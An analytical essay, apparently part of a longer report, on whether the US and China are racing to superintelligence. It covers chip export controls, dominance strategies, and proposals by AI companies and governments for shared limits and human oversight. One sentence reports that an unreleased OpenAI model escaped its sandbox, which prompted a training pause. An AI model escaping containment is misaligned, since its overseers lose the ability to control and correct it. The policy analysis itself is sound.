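In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China was not racing to AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and wanted AI mainly to help the economy move beyond cheap exports.

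Official plans support this reading. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. Funding also supports this reading. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government also had not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

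A secret project might still exist. Suppose American analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that China has one. If 70 per cent of such projects would visibly concentrate chips, and 10 per cent of governments without a project would do so anyway, then seeing no concentration should lower the analysts' estimate to 25 per cent. A government that expects the loser of the race to be at the winner's mercy would still find that alarming.

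There is also evidence of real rivalry. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, and reports that the authorities had warned Chinese AI leaders not to travel to the United States. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

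These accounts are partly compatible. China can compete hard to use AI in factories and weapons without trying to be first to superintelligence. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls this kind of competition a "diffusion marathon". A country that falls behind in a marathon can catch up later, so it has less reason to take desperate measures than one losing a race to superintelligence.

China's limited computing capacity is weak evidence about which contest it is in, because American policy has deliberately restricted its supply of chips. The Australian university UTS (2025) described Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to the best American ones. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of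 the world's largest, in Tennessee. This gap might mean that China is not trying to race, or that it is trying and cannot get the chips.

The evidence that the Chinese state had made superintelligence a goal was thin through the spring of 2026. Much of it predates the rapid advances later that year, which may have changed minds in Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks the difference in outlook is dangerous. He asked whether nuclear deterrence could have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the weapons could do. If Chinese officials think of AI as something like electricity and Americans as something like the atomic bomb, Americans may see a bid for supremacy in a large Chinese data centre that its builders consider routine.

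### Moves and countermoves over chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials at first wanted to stop anyone from misusing AI, then came to focus on China. American policy came to aim both to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down.

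The controls and China's response fit Wendt's loop of action and interpretation. American officials feared what China might do with advanced AI. Chinese leaders saw a rival trying to hold back their economy and pushed for domestic chips. Americans could then point out that China was becoming harder to restrain. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the restrictions were at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

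The United States later loosened the controls. Under President Trump, the government shifted its priority towards getting other countries to use American chips and models, and it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China on certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to sell its main rival the chips needed to build it. The reversal is good evidence of choice, since international anarchy had not changed between the two administrations.

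The chip sales did not reassure China much, however. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China developing its own, so Beijing could reasonably see the sales as a way to keep it dependent. In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips contained hidden means of tracking or disabling them, which the company denied. UTS (2025) expected Beijing to respond by keeping the chips out of government and defence work and pushing harder for self-sufficiency. By Kydd's standard, the sales were a poor signal of good intentions, because a state seeking dominance might also have made them.

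On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public. Rendall and colleagues had observed that neither country yet had the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the draft moves China slightly closer to them. It shows competitive pressure, since China is adopting a kind of measure that the United States first used against it. But a government with valuable technology might also want such controls for commercial reasons.

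At a panel discussion on US-China technology rivalry, reported by Sinica Podcast, one speaker said the rivalry was real "because both sides believe it is". Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, answered that rivalry serves particular people and interests. Both may be right, because companies and officials with something to gain helped spread the belief, and each government's conduct has since given the other more reason to believe it.

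### Seeking dominance to make the world safe

A government might also seek to dominate AI for everyone's benefit. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed this for the United States and its allies in 2024. They would race until they had a healthy lead, then use part of that lead to slow down during the intelligence explosion and make their systems safe. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer it a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepted rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

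Amodei's "entente strategy", published the same year, is similar but more demanding. As Transformer summarizes it, allied countries would advance quickly while denying chips to their rivals. Authoritarian states could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior AI-equipped military.

A state is malign in Tang's sense if it deliberately threatens others, even if its goals are noble. Wanting a lead is not malign, and neither is building one to defend oneself and gain time for safety research. Whether the coalition passes Tang's test therefore depends on what it would do if China refused its deal. If it let China carry on, it would pass, but an unsafe Chinese system might appear a year or two later, and the plan would have failed. If it sabotaged Chinese data centres or threatened the government until it gave in, it would be malign. Tang does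 not excuse states that conquer their neighbours out of sincere fear, so it would be odd to excuse coercion because the concern behind it was sincere. Aschenbrenner's deal is supposed to succeed because China would have no better option, so it contains at least an implied threat. In Amodei's version, as Transformer describes it, the threat is explicit.

A coalition that banned dangerous AI projects everywhere, including in its own countries, and used force only against those who broke the ban would resemble Wendt's collective security more than conquest. Aschenbrenner's coalition would instead enforce limits on others that it had not accepted for itself before it won.

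Chinese leaders would face a severe dilemma of interpretation. The coalition's data centres, secrecy and promises would look the same whether it meant to protect the world or to rule it. To be safe, China would need American leaders to mean what they said, their successors to keep the promise once they had overwhelming power, and the engineers to keep control of the system. If Beijing were 90 per cent sure of each of these, given the ones before it, it would be only 73 per cent sure of all three, well below the 92 per cent that a state facing conquest needed in the earlier example. So Chinese leaders could think the coalition probably sincere and still decide to race, or to attack its data centres before it won.

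Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the sharing also begins too late to work as a costly signal, because by then China can no longer affect the outcome. The coalition could offer inspections or joint control much earlier, but this would use up some of the lead the plan depends on.

On Wendt's account, the plan also casts the coalition as guardian, its allies as dependents, and China as a suspect whose weakness is a condition of everyone else's safety. Gorbachev treated the United States as a partner in the hope that it would become one. Aschenbrenner's plan would treat China as an opponent and promises partnership at the end, when China would have had years to learn the role of opponent. Samm Sacks saw a small example of this at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as Washington released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance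 made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Rendall and colleagues add practical objections. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The plan also depends on an American government using its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that.

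Even victory might not last. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what good it is to beat rivals to AGI "and then stand by while they catch up". To stay safely ahead, the winner would have to use permanent coercion to stop everyone else from catching up. Otherwise, it would have raced for a lead of only a year or two. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would bring complete domination, and argue that international cooperation could secure most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

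The best defence of Aschenbrenner is that someone will build superintelligence anyway. If China would build it recklessly whatever the United States did, a lead would at least give the more careful side some time. But the evidence for this view of Chinese intentions is weak, and acting on that view could help make it true.

### The companies' proposals for restraint

In 2026 some leading AI companies began to argue for slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments, discussed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 2026).

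OpenAI later said that it had paused training and testing in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Whatever the exact dates, a leading developer held back without waiting for its rivals, which shows some room for choice. But a company can sustain a short pause more easily than a long one, and OpenAI wanted others to be bound to slow down too, a position reflected in the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

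On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers could set common limits by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, while acknowledging that they would show competitors where the company stood.

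On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

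Altman and Brockman have stag-hunt preferences, since they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. A limit at the frontier would also bind the leading companies first, so the proposal is not simply a way to hold back weaker competitors. However, it does not specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. In the same OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and note that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. The proposal shows a wish for restraint, but no one has yet had to give anything up to comply with it.

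Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures in return and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. The exchange is a small case of reciprocity between direct competitors, each of which revealed something it would normally keep secret. Kaplan agreed on the need to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but he thought perplexity was a flawed basis for a limit. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training and leaves out the second, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies could therefore game a limit on perplexity, or put more effort into the second stage.

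Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares publicly downloadable models with equal perplexity, meaning they are equally good at predicting text. Their measured abilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a substantial slowdown, but companies would keep competing in everything the cap did not cover.

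None of this yet includes Chinese developers. In September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards, with the United States leading the effort. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust Washington with that role. Rules that one side writes and both must follow would have a milder form of the same problem as Aschenbrenner's plan.

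### What governments have done

American and Chinese officials began a week of discussions on AI safety on 21 September 2026, which shows that the two governments can at least treat the danger as shared. Yet US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Transformer names as the American lead in planning such talks, had written earlier in the year that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. He was treating safety as part of the competition between nations.

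China has made several public offers of cooperation. In February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that summer Premier Li Qiang announced a plan calling for global solidarity and common technical standards. But the international network of safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a missed opportunity, but China's offers are weaker evidence of its intentions than they suggest, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. The offers do show that China has options other than racing, and the United States could have tested them at little risk by accepting some.

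President Trump's statements that autumn varied considerably. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan from the same month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In October he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November, Reuters reported, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

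The slogan describes a prize that only one side can have, whereas the November remark about guardrails makes American restraint depend on what China does. A president who holds the second view might accept a mutual limit he could verify. Trump voiced both views within two months, which suggests that the international situation does not dictate either. But China is the reason not to go too far in nearly every version, and Trump did not publicly propose a limit that would bind both countries.

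Britain has tried to start from the common interest. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China are both G20 members, so neither would have to join a group led by the other. A country that is not competing for first place may also find it easier than either of them to propose rules that both could accept.

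G20 agreements are not legally binding, however, so one would not require Washington or Beijing to slow down. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September. Britain could pass the law without waiting for other countries, so its delay suggests that even a government campaigning for restraint hesitates to bind its own companies before other governments bind theirs.
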